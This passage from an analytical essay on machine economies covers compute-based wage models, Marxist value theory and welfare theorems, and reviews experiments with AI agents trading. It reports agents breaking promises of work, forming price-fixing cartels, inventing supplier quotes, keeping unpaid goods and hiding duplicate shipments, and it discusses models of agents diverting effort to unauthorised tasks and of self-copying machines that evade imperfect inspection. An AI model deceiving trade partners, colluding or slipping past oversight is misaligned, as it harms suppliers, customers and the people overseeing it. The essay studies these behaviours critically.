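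Suppose 100 people each do work that would take 10 units of compute to replace, so C is 1,000. If A is 2, each person earns 10 × 2 = 20, however large the economy grows.

| Compute, Q | Total output | Total wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 99,000 | 200,000 | 2,000 | 1% |
| 999,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.1% |

Labour's share of income tends to zero even though nobody's wage falls. Restrepo estimates the compute equivalent of one brain at up to 10¹⁸ operations per second, and cites an estimate that the economy's compute could one day reach 10⁵⁴. Eight billion people would then supply less than one part in 10²⁵ of the total compute.

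He also finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, although some workers could lose. He reasons that a group of workers could always withdraw into a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so an efficient economy can't pay workers as a whole less than that. This holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production in the zone also required land or energy, workers there would have to compete with the machines for them. Restrepo expects AGI to increase the supply of both, but a growing machine economy would also use more of both.

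The same limit would apply to self-owning programs. In Restrepo's model, the method of turning compute into work is knowledge that everyone can use, so nobody earns anything from owning it. A program that kept its design secret could charge more until rivals matched it. Over time, a program's earnings would depend mainly on the hardware it owned.

But the model doesn't establish who would own that hardware. Restrepo assumes a competitive economy in which each input earns what it adds to output. A is the shadow price of compute, which a public board could charge as easily as a private owner. He himself suggests that a society could treat compute as a public resource, like land, and distribute the returns broadly. His result therefore doesn't support premise 5, but it makes the premise more important, because if nearly all income comes from compute, private ownership of compute almost entirely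 determines who is rich.

### Whether machines can create value

Marxists ask whether there could be any profit at all without human workers. In Marx's theory, the value of a product is the labour time that society needs to produce it. Suppose a machine takes 1,000 hours of labour to build and makes 1,000 parts before it wears out. It passes on one hour of value to each part. If a worker also spends two hours on each part, the part is worth three hours. If the worker's wages for those two hours buy goods that took one hour to make, the other hour is surplus value, which Marx regarded as the source of profit.

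On the usual Marxist view, a machine only transfers to its products the value that went into making it. A firm that automates before its rivals can still profit by selling at the old price with lower costs. When the rivals catch up, the price falls and the extra profit disappears. If every firm replaced all its workers, production would create no new value, and capitalism would have eliminated the source of its profits.

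Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff question how far this reasoning extends. Their 2019 book *Inhuman Power* uses Marxist ideas to examine, in the words of Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, "a capitalist project beyond and without human involvement". Dyer-Witheford and colleagues accept that the AI of their time was a machine in Marx's sense, with abilities confined to narrow domains. A general AI might be different. Kjøsen had already raised the possibility in a conference paper called *Do Androids Dream of Surplus Value?*

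The case for counting a general AI as labour starts from the abilities that Marx thought made workers special. Workers can plan what they make before making it, which is how he distinguished an architect from a bee. They can also turn to almost any task, and can produce more in a day than their upkeep requires. None of these abilities seems to require a human body. If a general AI planned its work, moved between jobs and needed two hours of machine work a day for its upkeep, the rest of its day could yield a surplus in the same way. Capitalism could then continue after people had left production altogether.

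Marx also had a social condition. Workers must own their ability to work, so that they can sell it for a limited time, and they must have to sell it because they lack equipment of their own. A general AI owned by a company would not meet this condition, however clever it was, because the company would have bought the machine rather than its working time. A program that owned itself but had to rent its hardware would meet it. So even if machines can labour in Marx's sense, a machine economy would be capitalist in his sense only under some kinds of ownership.

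The opposing Marxist view is that value expresses a relation among people, who compare their work by exchanging its products. If so, machines could exchange goods indefinitely without creating value.

Economists outside the Marxist tradition would question whether it matters if machines create value. In the early 1980s, John Roemer showed that the arithmetic of surplus works for inputs other than labor. In the standard models, a profitable economy uses less than one unit of steel, directly and indirectly, to produce a unit of steel, so one could equally call steel the source of profit. Private owners could therefore earn profits from machines whether or not the machines create value. The definition of capitalist practice used here doesn't depend on whether they do, either. The Marxist debate does give a reason to examine the position of the machine workers, which a definition based only on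 ownership and profit could leave out.

Dyer-Witheford and colleagues oppose capitalism without people. According to the book's description on AbeBooks, they see AI as an "ultimate weapon for capital" and think only a communist revolution could stop it from making humans obsolete or turning them into a species of wage-earning transhumans.

### Land's single process

The English philosopher Nick Land goes further and treats capital and machine intelligence as one process. *Machinic Desire* (1993) describes the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself out of its enemies' resources. *Teleoplexy* (2014) gives a more sober account, in which commerce and technology reinforce each other. Profit pays for better machines, which bring more profit, and the growth of this loop becomes its own purpose.

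In a 2013 blog post, *Against Orthogonality*, Land rejects the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. He argues that the drives Omohundro treats as means to other ends, such as acquiring resources and improving oneself, are the only ends that advanced intelligence really has. On this view, a machine built to prove theorems would eventually care about becoming more capable and not about theorems.

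The claim that capital and intelligence are identical can't be tested as it stands, because it depends on what the words mean. A central planner that put all its output into better chips would fit the loop without private owners or markets. Land could call this planner capital, but then "capital" would no longer mean private ownership, and his view would not support premise 5.

Two narrower claims can be tested. One is that machine intelligence advances faster where private profit guides investment than where states or universities do. Researchers could compare private, state and university projects, though they would have to allow for differences in spending and for ideas shared between projects. The other is that systems drop their original goals in favour of self-improvement as they become more capable. An experiment could make AI agents of different abilities choose between achieving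 their goal and becoming more capable. If the more capable agents kept to the goal as often as the less capable ones, that would count against Land.

### Other ways to hold capital

Lange's scheme is the best-developed form of common ownership with internal prices. Its weak point for machines with separate aims is that they would have to choose what the board should maximise. The machines could vote, but one that can copy itself could multiply its votes. Weighting votes by what each machine contributed to the common stock would prevent this, but would make the votes resemble shares in a company.

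A smaller-scale alternative is for the members of each pool to own its equipment together and divide the proceeds, while the pools trade with one another. Breit and Lange (1934), in *The Way to the Socialist Planned Economy*, proposed a version for people, with self-managed workers' cooperatives that anybody could join. Without open membership, a successful cooperative could stop admitting members and become a group of private owners who hired outsiders.

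Copying causes trouble for an open pool too. Suppose a pool of 100 machines produces 1,000 units of energy and gives each member 10. One member then makes 900 copies of itself, all of which join. If the pool cannot produce more, each of the 1,000 members gets one unit, and the copier and its copies collect 901 between them. The pool could count each group of copies as one member, but it would have to detect slightly altered copies that claimed to be unrelated. It could also charge an entry fee, which would keep out copies that brought nothing with them, but also the poor machines that open membership was meant to admit.

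The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed offer networks, which do away with money. Participants state what they would give and what they want in return, and software looks for combinations that satisfy everyone. For example, machine A has chips and wants batteries, B has batteries and wants sensors, and C has sensors and wants chips. No two of them can swap directly, but the software can send A's chips to C, C's sensors to B and B's batteries to A. Kidney exchanges already do something similar for patients whose willing donors don't match them.

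People mostly use money because they can't search through millions of possible chains of swaps. Machines could search far more of them, so they might need money less. They would still have to settle how many chips a battery is worth, and these ratios would function much like prices. Swaps are harder to arrange when one side delivers later. If machine C wants its chips next month, machine A has to give it a promise, and C may want to trade that promise to another machine for steel. Once other machines accept A's promises in this way, they have started to use them as money.

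Offer networks also do not determine who owns capital. A machine that owned every power station in a region could join such a network and offer electricity in return for a year of another machine's work, which would be hiring without money.

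## Whether the machines themselves would benefit

The sixth premise is that the machines would benefit from markets, secure property and private capital. They could have all three and still be worse off than under some other arrangement. The best-known support for the premise is a theorem about human markets.

### The first welfare theorem

The first welfare theorem states that, under certain conditions, a market in which supply equals demand for everything allocates goods efficiently, meaning that nobody could gain from a different allocation without somebody else losing. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) lists the usual conditions. Everything that matters to the participants must have a price. Trades must not create costs or benefits for third parties that no price covers. Every participant must be too small to influence prices. Finally, there must always be some small change that each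 participant would prefer.

To prove this, suppose another feasible allocation would make machine A better off and nobody worse off. A's share must cost more than A could afford, or A would have bought it already. Everyone else's share must cost at least what they spent, or they could have bought something better with the money left over. At market prices, the new allocation therefore costs more in total than the old one. But firms have already chosen the production plans worth the most at those prices, so no such allocation is feasible.

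A machine with a limited goal could violate the last condition. Suppose a machine built to prove 1,000 theorems has finished and still owns 50 chips. Another machine could use them at no loss to the first, but the market may leave them idle because nothing offered in return would further their owner's goal.

An efficient allocation can still leave some machines with almost nothing. Economists usually turn to the second welfare theorem, by which markets can, under further conditions, reach any efficient allocation if somebody redistributes wealth first. In a later paper with the same main title, Perrier (2026) argues that the theorem may fail when participants can modify themselves or when their preferences depend on the context. There may then be no stable way to tell who has gained.

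### Conditions that machines could meet or break

Machines might meet some of the conditions better than people do. For example, if monitoring were cheap enough, they could meter the heat that each data centre releases into a river and charge for it. Other harms to third parties would be harder to price, such as the risk that a flaw in widely shared software lets one machine's mistake disable thousands of others.

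A more unusual problem is that others may be able to edit a machine's preferences. Suppose machine C sells batteries and finds a way to change B's goal from proving theorems to collecting batteries. B now buys from C willingly, and every trade leaves it better off by its new goal, even though B is ruined when judged by its old goal. Perrier's version of the theorem therefore requires that no participant can change another's beliefs or preferences without paying for it or being subject to some rule.

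Perrier counts the welfare of people, self-directed AI agents, and AI systems whose welfare matters for moral reasons such as sentience. The paper's other two categories of AI, tools and delegates that act for somebody else, do not count. If every machine is a tool, the result is the ordinary theorem, and an efficient market could run entirely on machines without benefiting any of them. Perrier does not claim that any current AI system has welfare. A machine that owns capital and pursues its own aims would qualify as a self-directed agent.

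Such an owner would often rely on delegates whose goals might differ slightly from its own. Perrier puts a limit on the resulting damage. If a delegate's valuation of any affordable purchase is always within 3 points of the owner's, on a common scale, the owner ends up at most 6 points below the best it could have afforded.

Copying raises a different problem, because the theorem takes the list of participants as given. A market with ten rich machines and a market with a thousand poor copies could both be efficient, and the theorem provides no way to rank them.

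### Trades that large machines would refuse

Traders large enough to affect one another can miss gains that both of them want. In the two-agent version of *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, a fixed stock of money circulates between agents A and B. A spends a fraction p of its money on B's products and the rest on its own, while B spends a fraction q on A's products. In the long run, A holds this fraction of all the money:

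q/(p + q)

The more A buys from B, the less money A has to spend in later rounds. Suppose each agent gets 1 unit of value per dollar from its own products and 1.5 from the other's. If they start with equal amounts of money, their long-run values are:

| | B buys only from A | B buys only from itself |
|---|---|---|
| **A buys only from B** | 0.75 each | A 0, B 1 |
| **A buys only from itself** | A 1, B 0 | 0.5 each |

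Both agents would prefer mutual trade to no trade, but each does better by buying its own products whatever the other does, so they end up with 0.5 each. Trade can last only if each agent gets at least twice as much value per dollar from the other's products as from its own. Even then, the agents may still not trade, because an agent that buys from a partner that never buys back eventually runs out of money.

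In a version with two powerful agents and two weak ones, every buyer gets more value per dollar from a powerful seller. The powerful agents therefore never buy from the weak ones. The weak agents gain nothing from the powerful ones because they can't afford to buy from them.

These results depend on fixed spending patterns and a closed loop of money. In the model, B's prices don't fall as B runs out of money, whereas in an ordinary market lower prices could bring A back as a buyer. The earlier example of chips and batteries showed that a machine that is worse at making everything can still have something worth buying. The model is more useful as an example of what could go wrong in a machine economy with only a few very large traders.

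### Selection for reinvestment

Even an efficient market could move wealth towards owners that use it only to grow. Suppose capital earns 10% a period. One owner reinvests half of its income and spends the rest on proving theorems, so its capital grows by 5% a period. Another reinvests 90%, so its capital grows by 9%. If they start with equal amounts, the second holds about 98% of the total after 100 periods.

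This need not be bad for the second owner's aims. After about 43 periods, it also spends more on theorems than the first does, because a tenth of its income is by then more than half of the first owner's. A patient machine might choose this path for the sake of the theorems. But it would lose ground to a third owner that reinvested everything:

| Share of income reinvested | Growth per period | Share of capital after 50 periods | Share after 100 periods |
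|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 6% | 1% |
| 90% | 9% | 37% | 28% |
| 100% | 10% | 58% | 71% |

At the start, the three owners together spend 20% of their income on something other than growth. After 100 periods, they spend about 3%.

The first owner is still about 130 times richer than when it started, so a shrinking share doesn't by itself make it poor. But it does lose if it needs something in fixed supply. Suppose the first two owners are the only bidders for 100 units of energy, and each receives energy in proportion to its capital. The first owner's supply then falls from 50 units to about 2.

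An experiment with current AI systems shows how quickly selection can remove what the market doesn't reward. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave populations of 20 agents multiplication and subtraction problems with five-digit numbers. All the agents ran on the same language model and differed only in their instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, an altered copy of a profitable agent replaced it.

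In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid for every token (a short piece of text) they wrote. Average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The agents received no feedback and did not know the payment rules, so they were not choosing to save money by writing less. Agents that wrote out less of their working made more mistakes, but they stayed in the market because they paid for fewer tokens.

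Pilgrim and colleagues chose two traits that they expected to change together, and the agents neither owned capital nor traded with one another, so the experiment can't show how often such losses would occur in a real economy. The first market also shows the remedy, since selection preserved accuracy when somebody penalized errors. But there might be no customer to do this for a machine's private aims.

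### Machines that make only machines

Jeffrey Ely and Szentes show how selection could act through software that buyers don't fully understand. In their model economy, the supply of electricity is fixed, and output can become either new hardware, which lasts for one period, or consumption goods for people.

Suppose H units of hardware produce 10√H units of output from the available electricity. Replacing the hardware takes H units, so people can consume

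10√H − H

This is largest when H is 25. Output is then 50, of which half replaces the hardware and half goes to people.

Each machine runs software with a parameter h, the number of copies of itself the machine makes before it starts making consumption goods. In the efficient economy, h is 1, so each machine makes one replacement and then one unit of goods. People still decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can always unplug it.

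Suppose a copying error creates a few machines with h at 1.05. If buyers can read the software perfectly, they can refuse to pay anything for these machines. A firm that owned one would lose money by letting it make extra copies, so the firm would give it less electricity and these machines would not spread. But if every machine sold for what it cost to make, firms would not care whether they produced machines or goods, and the faster copiers would take over. Ely and Szentes therefore show that some prices keep the efficient economy stable, not that all market prices do.

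Next, suppose buyers can't read the software and see only a signal,

S = number of copies the parent machine made + error

The error is never larger than some amount a in either direction. Normal machines produce signals between 1 − a and 1 + a, so any machine with a signal in that range sells at the normal price. A machine that makes slightly too many copies will usually produce a signal in the same range. Even if buyers destroyed every copy with a suspicious signal, its line would multiply in each generation by at least

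h × G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x.

For example, suppose errors near zero are the most common and become steadily rarer up to a limit of 0.1. For a machine that makes 1.05 copies, the formula gives about 0.92, so strict enough buyers could make its line shrink. For one that makes 1.01 copies, it gives about 1.005, so the line grows whatever buyers do. More precise signals only change which machines escape. With errors of at most 0.01, buyers could stop the machine that makes 1.01 copies but not one that makes 1.0001. Machines with small enough deviations escape because reducing the deviation lowers the chance of detection much faster than it lowers the copying advantage.

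The only stable outcome is therefore that machines make only machines. In the numerical example, hardware grows to 100 units, which produce 100 units of output. All of that output is replacement hardware, so people consume nothing.

The result holds however good the inspection is, as long as it is imperfect, but it gives only the direction of change, not the speed. With errors of at most 0.01, the minimum growth in the example is at most about 0.005% per generation. At that rate, a line would take about 14,000 generations to double, and buyers might find a better test in that time. The proof also assumes that errors become gradually rarer as they approach the limit. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely and larger ones never occurred, the formula would no longer show that small deviations spread.

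The losers in Ely and Szentes's model are human consumers, and the paper does not extend the result to machine owners. That extension is an inference. If the owners were machines that wanted theorems, and they relied on hardware whose software they couldn't inspect perfectly, copying could crowd out theorem proving just as it crowds out consumption. A machine that wanted only to have as many copies of itself as possible would count the same outcome as a success.

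### When prices pull agents back

Prices may restrain AI agents better if selection doesn't change the agents' goals. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divide their computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without doing what the owner wanted. Each agent values both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task.

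If many agents divert effort from useful work, firms have less reason to hire people to work alongside them, and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful work more profitable, which draws agents back to it. But diversion also raises the risk of a common loss that destroys part of the economy's output but not the agents' scores. If there is a 20% chance of losing half of all output, useful work earns an agent 9 on average instead of 10. This encourages more diversion, which raises the risk further. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

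The owners and workers in Pinter's model are human. For prices to have the same effect in a machine-dominated economy, another scarce resource, such as energy, would have to become cheaper instead of labour. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates implied fairly little diversion. This is weak evidence, since nobody has measured these quantities.

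### Copies at subsistence

A self-owning program that anyone can copy would earn little more than the cost of running it. In his book The Age of Em, Robin Hanson expects the same of emulations, which are software copies of human minds.

According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, he similarly argues that if new minds receive resources from a common pool, their numbers will probably grow until resources run short, because selection favours those that reproduce most. Expansion into space would only delay this. One participant pointed out that the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, while a population can grow exponentially. Between years 10 and 20, the volume would grow eightfold, but a population that doubled every year would grow about a thousandfold.

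Bostrom's solution is for parents to provide for their copies from their own resources. This protects those who don't copy themselves, but it doesn't make the typical mind well off. Suppose two machines own 100 units of energy each, and a mind needs one unit to run. The first makes no copies, while the second makes 99 and divides its energy equally among them and itself. The first machine still has 100 units, but 100 of the 101 minds have only the one unit they need to run.

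Whether this is bad for the copies depends on what they want. An emulation of a person might want leisure, which it could no longer afford. A hundred copies that cared only about the total number of theorems proved might prefer subsistence, because any energy spent on comfort would mean fewer theorems.

### An economy with no purpose outside itself

Scott Alexander's essay *Ascended Economy?* imagines a market that ends up serving nobody's purposes. It starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a customer drives her child to soccer practice. Software and robots then replace the staff, an automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Every step is profitable, but Alexander calls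 the result "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless."

A machine economy could consist of just a steel company that accepts mining robots as payment and a robot company that accepts steel. The two could keep expanding by supplying each other, even if nobody else wanted steel or robots. Both would meet their targets, so they would benefit in the limited sense that a thermostat benefits when the room reaches the set temperature.

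Alexander doubts that such a loop would form except by accident. The first companies have to sell to people, later ones sell to those companies, and people remain the ultimate shareholders. He still worries about long chains of companies, each serving a slightly different purpose from the one before. If each link preserved 99% of the previous purpose, a chain of 100 links would preserve about 37%. A loop would also need to pay for itself. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) proposes testing this by checking whether the savings generated by capital and artificial labour cover what the two need to continue.

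### Agreements to limit growth

Intelligent machines could foresee these outcomes. Alexander's most hopeful suggestion is that automated companies might set up a rule of law among themselves to protect growth. They could go further and require each new copy to start with a minimum endowment, make every owner spend part of its income on its own aims, or ban hardware that runs software inspectors can't read.

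The basic version of Pinter's model offers an argument for this kind of restraint. Each owner ignores how its investment affects shared risk, so a small coordinated cut in AI capacity can make people better off. But in an example with two industries, cutting capacity in one makes people worse off, because it changes prices and weakens the other industry's incentive to do useful work. Machines that wanted to limit competition would therefore need detailed knowledge of the whole economy, which markets are supposed to make unnecessary.

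They could also reward useful behaviour without capping growth. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that can spend resources on helping people. Selection can favour helpers if systems of the same type tend to fail together and people choose to restore those that helped them. Suppose one line of machines grows by 10% a year for nine years and then loses 90% of its members in the tenth. It ends the decade at about 24% of its original size. A second line grows by only 5% a year because it spends resources on helping people, but its net loss from the failure is only 20% because they restore it. It ends the decade about 24% larger than it started.

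Machines might insure one another in the same way, although Lo and Zhao's results concern help from people. They find that the advantage depends on restoring the right systems and disappears once the systems can recover on their own. Checking also burdens the systems that do it while others share the benefits, so selection may eliminate those systems too.

All these arrangements would move machines away from a free market, because owners could no longer copy themselves or invest as they pleased. The arrangements would also have to cover almost every owner. Suppose the members hold 99% of all capital and their capital grows by 5% a period, while one outsider holds 1% and its capital grows by 10%. The outsider would hold about 9% of the total after 50 periods and 51% after 100. The members would have plenty of time to notice, but if the outsider refused to join, they might have to freeze or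 seize its capital.

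## What present AI agents do when they can trade

Researchers cannot yet observe an economy run by AI, but they can give present AI agents a scarce resource and see how the agents divide it. The choice argument depends on whether agents choose exchange when they could allocate resources in other ways. An agent that haggles skilfully after a person tells it to sell a bicycle shows only that it can follow instructions and bargain.

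A fair test would give several agents separate aims and let them trade a scarce resource, seize it, pool it or put one agent in charge of it. Their decisions would affect what they could do later, and the instructions would not favour any option. One 2026 experiment has several of these features, but its agents could not seize anything.

### Six agents and three puzzles a day

In *AI Agent Economics*, Lingyun Zhang and Shang Shang describe 24 small simulated worlds that lasted up to 25 days. Each world had six identical agents, which ran on either a GPT model from OpenAI or a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each agent started with 38 units of energy. It used 3 units a day to stay active and another 0.08 each time it called the model, and it dropped out permanently when its energy ran out.

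Agents earned energy by solving cybersecurity puzzles from a Google contest. Three puzzles arrived each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units of energy, which an automatic checker awarded only for correct answers. Only one agent could have each puzzle, so work was scarce too. The agents could send messages, vote, stand for office and transfer energy to one another. Zhang and Shang told them to survive but didn't tell them whether to trade, share, keep promises or cheat.

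In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, agents made 86 transfers, worth about 135 units of energy. Two of the worlds had no transfers, although the agents there had the same tools.

Many of the transfers look more like rescue than trade. The average transfer was about 1.6 units, roughly half a day's upkeep. In 34 cases, the recipient could not otherwise have met the next daily charge. The transfer covered the shortfall in 32 of those cases, and 30 of the recipients were still active after the charge. Agents also made 18 loans, which Zhang and Shang counted only if the agents had talked of a debt and the borrower returned something within a day. An agent may have good economic reasons to keep a neighbour going, but a gift is not evidence that it prefers prices to other ways of allocating energy.

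These societies were also very poor. The agents in the 12 worlds started with 2,736 units between them and earned only 944 more, by solving 62 puzzles. They lasted about 11 days on average. Agents running out of savings may treat one another differently than the owners of a fast-growing machine economy would.

Zhang and Shang also ran one world with no puzzles. Its agents sent 83 messages, and their leader decided on eight occasions how much of a public supply to hand out, but no agent transferred any energy. Zhang and Shang conclude that without production, accounts, communication and a means of payment did not lead to exchange. This is only one world, and its design allows another explanation. The agents dropped out when they used up a separate allowance of calls to the model, while they still had energy left, so a gift of energy could not have saved any of them.

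### An elected planner

In six of the 12 main worlds, the agents elected an allocator, which decided who got each puzzle. In the other six, they held the same elections, but the software assigned puzzles at random and the winner was a figurehead. Any consistent difference between the two groups should therefore come from the power to assign work, not from campaigning or holding office.

Zhang and Shang measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one party has everything. For each day, they averaged the coefficient for puzzles received so far with the one for current energy, and then they averaged the daily figures. The result was 0.085 higher in the worlds with an allocator. Most of the difference came from energy, whose coefficient was 0.149 higher, compared with 0.020 for puzzles. Agents that had dropped out counted as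 having no energy, so differences in survival also affect the result.

The evidence for this effect is fairly weak. Each model had three worlds with an allocator and three with a figurehead, so there are 400 ways to assign those labels within the two models. Ten of them would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, which gives a p-value of 0.025, exactly the limit Zhang and Shang had set for counting the result as a success. The increase was also much larger for GPT agents (0.122) than for DeepSeek agents (0.047).

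Elected allocators gave themselves work more often than figureheads received it by lottery. But worlds with an allocator also had 2.7 fewer days on which puzzles went unassigned, and the longest period that any agent went without work was 1.5 days shorter. Allocators therefore did better than the lottery at getting work to agents, but with more inequality. The experiment can't show whether an auction would have done better than either, because none of the worlds had one.

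Some agents did trade for work, but they offered votes in exchange. Three times in the main experiment, an agent voted for a candidate in return for a puzzle and received it after the election. Other candidates broke their promises. Agent 5 offered agent 4 one of the three puzzles for its vote, then won and gave the puzzles to others. It later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it".

Politics therefore appeared alongside exchange, and agents gained and lost access to work, the most valuable thing in these worlds, through elections. Zhang and Shang had supplied both the elections and the means of transferring energy, so the agents did not invent this arrangement. The software also enforced every balance, so agents could not rob each other. The experiment therefore provides evidence about scarcity and exchange but almost none about premise 4.

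### When energy stopped mattering

Zhang and Shang ran another 12 worlds with elected allocators, making one change in each group of four. They removed the instruction to survive from the first group and replaced political words with neutral symbols in the second. In the third, each agent's account still showed energy, but running out of it had no effect.

| Worlds | Number of worlds | Transfers | Loans | Promises of work | Promises kept | Votes exchanged for work |
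|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected allocator | 6 | 52 | 13 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Figurehead | 6 | 34 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No instruction to survive | 4 | 46 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Neutral words for politics | 4 | 47 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy has no effect | 4 | 1 | 0 | 36 | 9 | 5 |

Changing what energy did had a large effect on the number of transfers, while changing the wording had little. There were 41 transfers across four worlds where energy mattered and only one across the four matching worlds where it didn't. Where energy didn't matter, every agent lasted the full 25 days, so none needed rescuing.

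The agents still competed for puzzles, even though solving them no longer helped anyone survive. They held 89 contested elections and made 36 promises of work. They may have pursued the puzzles for their own sake because developers train these models to complete tasks, but Zhang and Shang didn't test this.

The fall from 41 transfers to one also depends heavily on the model. Two worlds of GPT agents account for 39 of the drop of 40. The DeepSeek agents had made hardly any transfers to begin with, but they made all the extra promises of work. Two current models differ this much under the same rules, so neither is a safe guide to what AI systems in general would do.

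### Selling colleagues' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) put AI agents into a market for real goods. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees in December 2025 and gave each $100. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. Then, for a week, each employee's Claude agent posted items, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting the employee.

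The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later met to hand over the goods. One employee received a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Participants rated the fairness of each deal, giving ratings close to 4 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

Anthropic also ran three simulated copies of the market in parallel. In two of the four markets, it randomly assigned each person's agent to run on either Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, and an Opus agent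 sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively didn't significantly improve its results. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews.

The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, while everyone else rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

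Project Deal can't show that agents would choose a market, because Anthropic set one up, supplied the money and promised to honour the deals. It is more useful as evidence about premise 6. As in the example of chips and batteries, the price determines how two traders split the gain, and a better bargainer can get a better price. A weaker machine might keep trading without realising how little of the gain it received. But the volunteers all worked for the company that made both models, and the agents had little reason to be hostile to one another.

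Only one purchase was for an agent's own benefit. An employee called Mikaela told her agent it could spend up to $5 on a gift for itself, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. The permission, the money and the idea of a gift all came from Mikaela, so the purchase doesn't show that Claude wants to own things. The agents also made arrangements without a price when people wanted them to. One offered a free day with its owner's dog, and a colleague's agent accepted.

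### Price fixing among vending machines

Agents that can trade well may still prefer not to compete. The testing company Andon Labs has studied this with simulated vending machines. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year, and its score is the money in its account at the end. In a version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another.

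The market and the profit motive are both part of the task. According to *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's safety documents, the Arena instructions for one Claude model also threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown. The agents' pursuit of profit is therefore weak evidence of what they would want if nobody had given them a goal.

The instructions do leave open how to make the money. Some agents formed cartels, which are agreements among sellers to keep prices high. The results varied widely from one model to the next:

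| Model | Price fixing in Andon Labs' simulations |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Never accepted an offer in five Arena runs |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Accepted offers in the Arena; formed cartels in 4 of 12 runs of other simulations |
| Claude Fable 5 | Started every cartel in the Arena; formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other simulations |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games |
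| Claude Opus 5.5 | Rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part |
| GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 | Did not collude |

The first three rows come from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and the others from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The samples are small, so a gap as wide as 9 against 4 would appear about one time in ten even if Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were equally likely to collude. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, although Andon Labs found that a larger share of its emails was about coordination.

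Cartels among the agents sometimes broke down. Suppose two machines sell cans that cost them $1 each, and 100 customers buy from whichever machine is cheaper. If both charge $3, they sell 50 cans each and make $100 each. If one cuts its price to $2.90, it sells all 100 and makes $190. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a game from summer 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

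Price fixing has also appeared in auctions. The forum post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes eight-round auctions in which three buyers and three sellers, all language models, could message one another. Every model tested used the messages to agree on minimum prices and enforce them.

Agents also deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 for a soda and told a rival supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the rival matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 wrote itself a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or its recorded reasoning showed that it had made the number up. Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer and then control its prices.

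This conduct weakens premise 2 more than premise 5. The agents willingly owned businesses and sought profit, but when sellers fix a price, it carries less information about what a can costs to supply, and an invented quote carries false information. Price fixing also violates the first welfare theorem's condition that every participant is too small to influence prices. Machines could therefore value trade and still undermine the competition that makes markets efficient.

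Selection wouldn't necessarily favour agents that collude. Fable 5 started all the cartels in its Arena runs and still finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. GPT-6 Sol won three of its four Arena games without colluding, though it deceived suppliers. But when running a business alone, Opus 5 averaged $11,182, while the better-behaved Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235. Collusion can't explain that difference, because the solo runs had no rivals to collude with.

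An agent's bank balance in a simulation may also be a poor guide to how it would do in a real business. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent businesses and try to make a profit from actual customers. Eight of the businesses on its page, including one that prints funeral programmes at short notice, had made 11 sales in total, and all eight were losing money.

### Complaints about work

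If AI agents hired one another, the hired agents might object to the terms. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall, Imas and Nguyen (2026) tested how working conditions affect the views that agents express, using 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent was "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarise a technical document.

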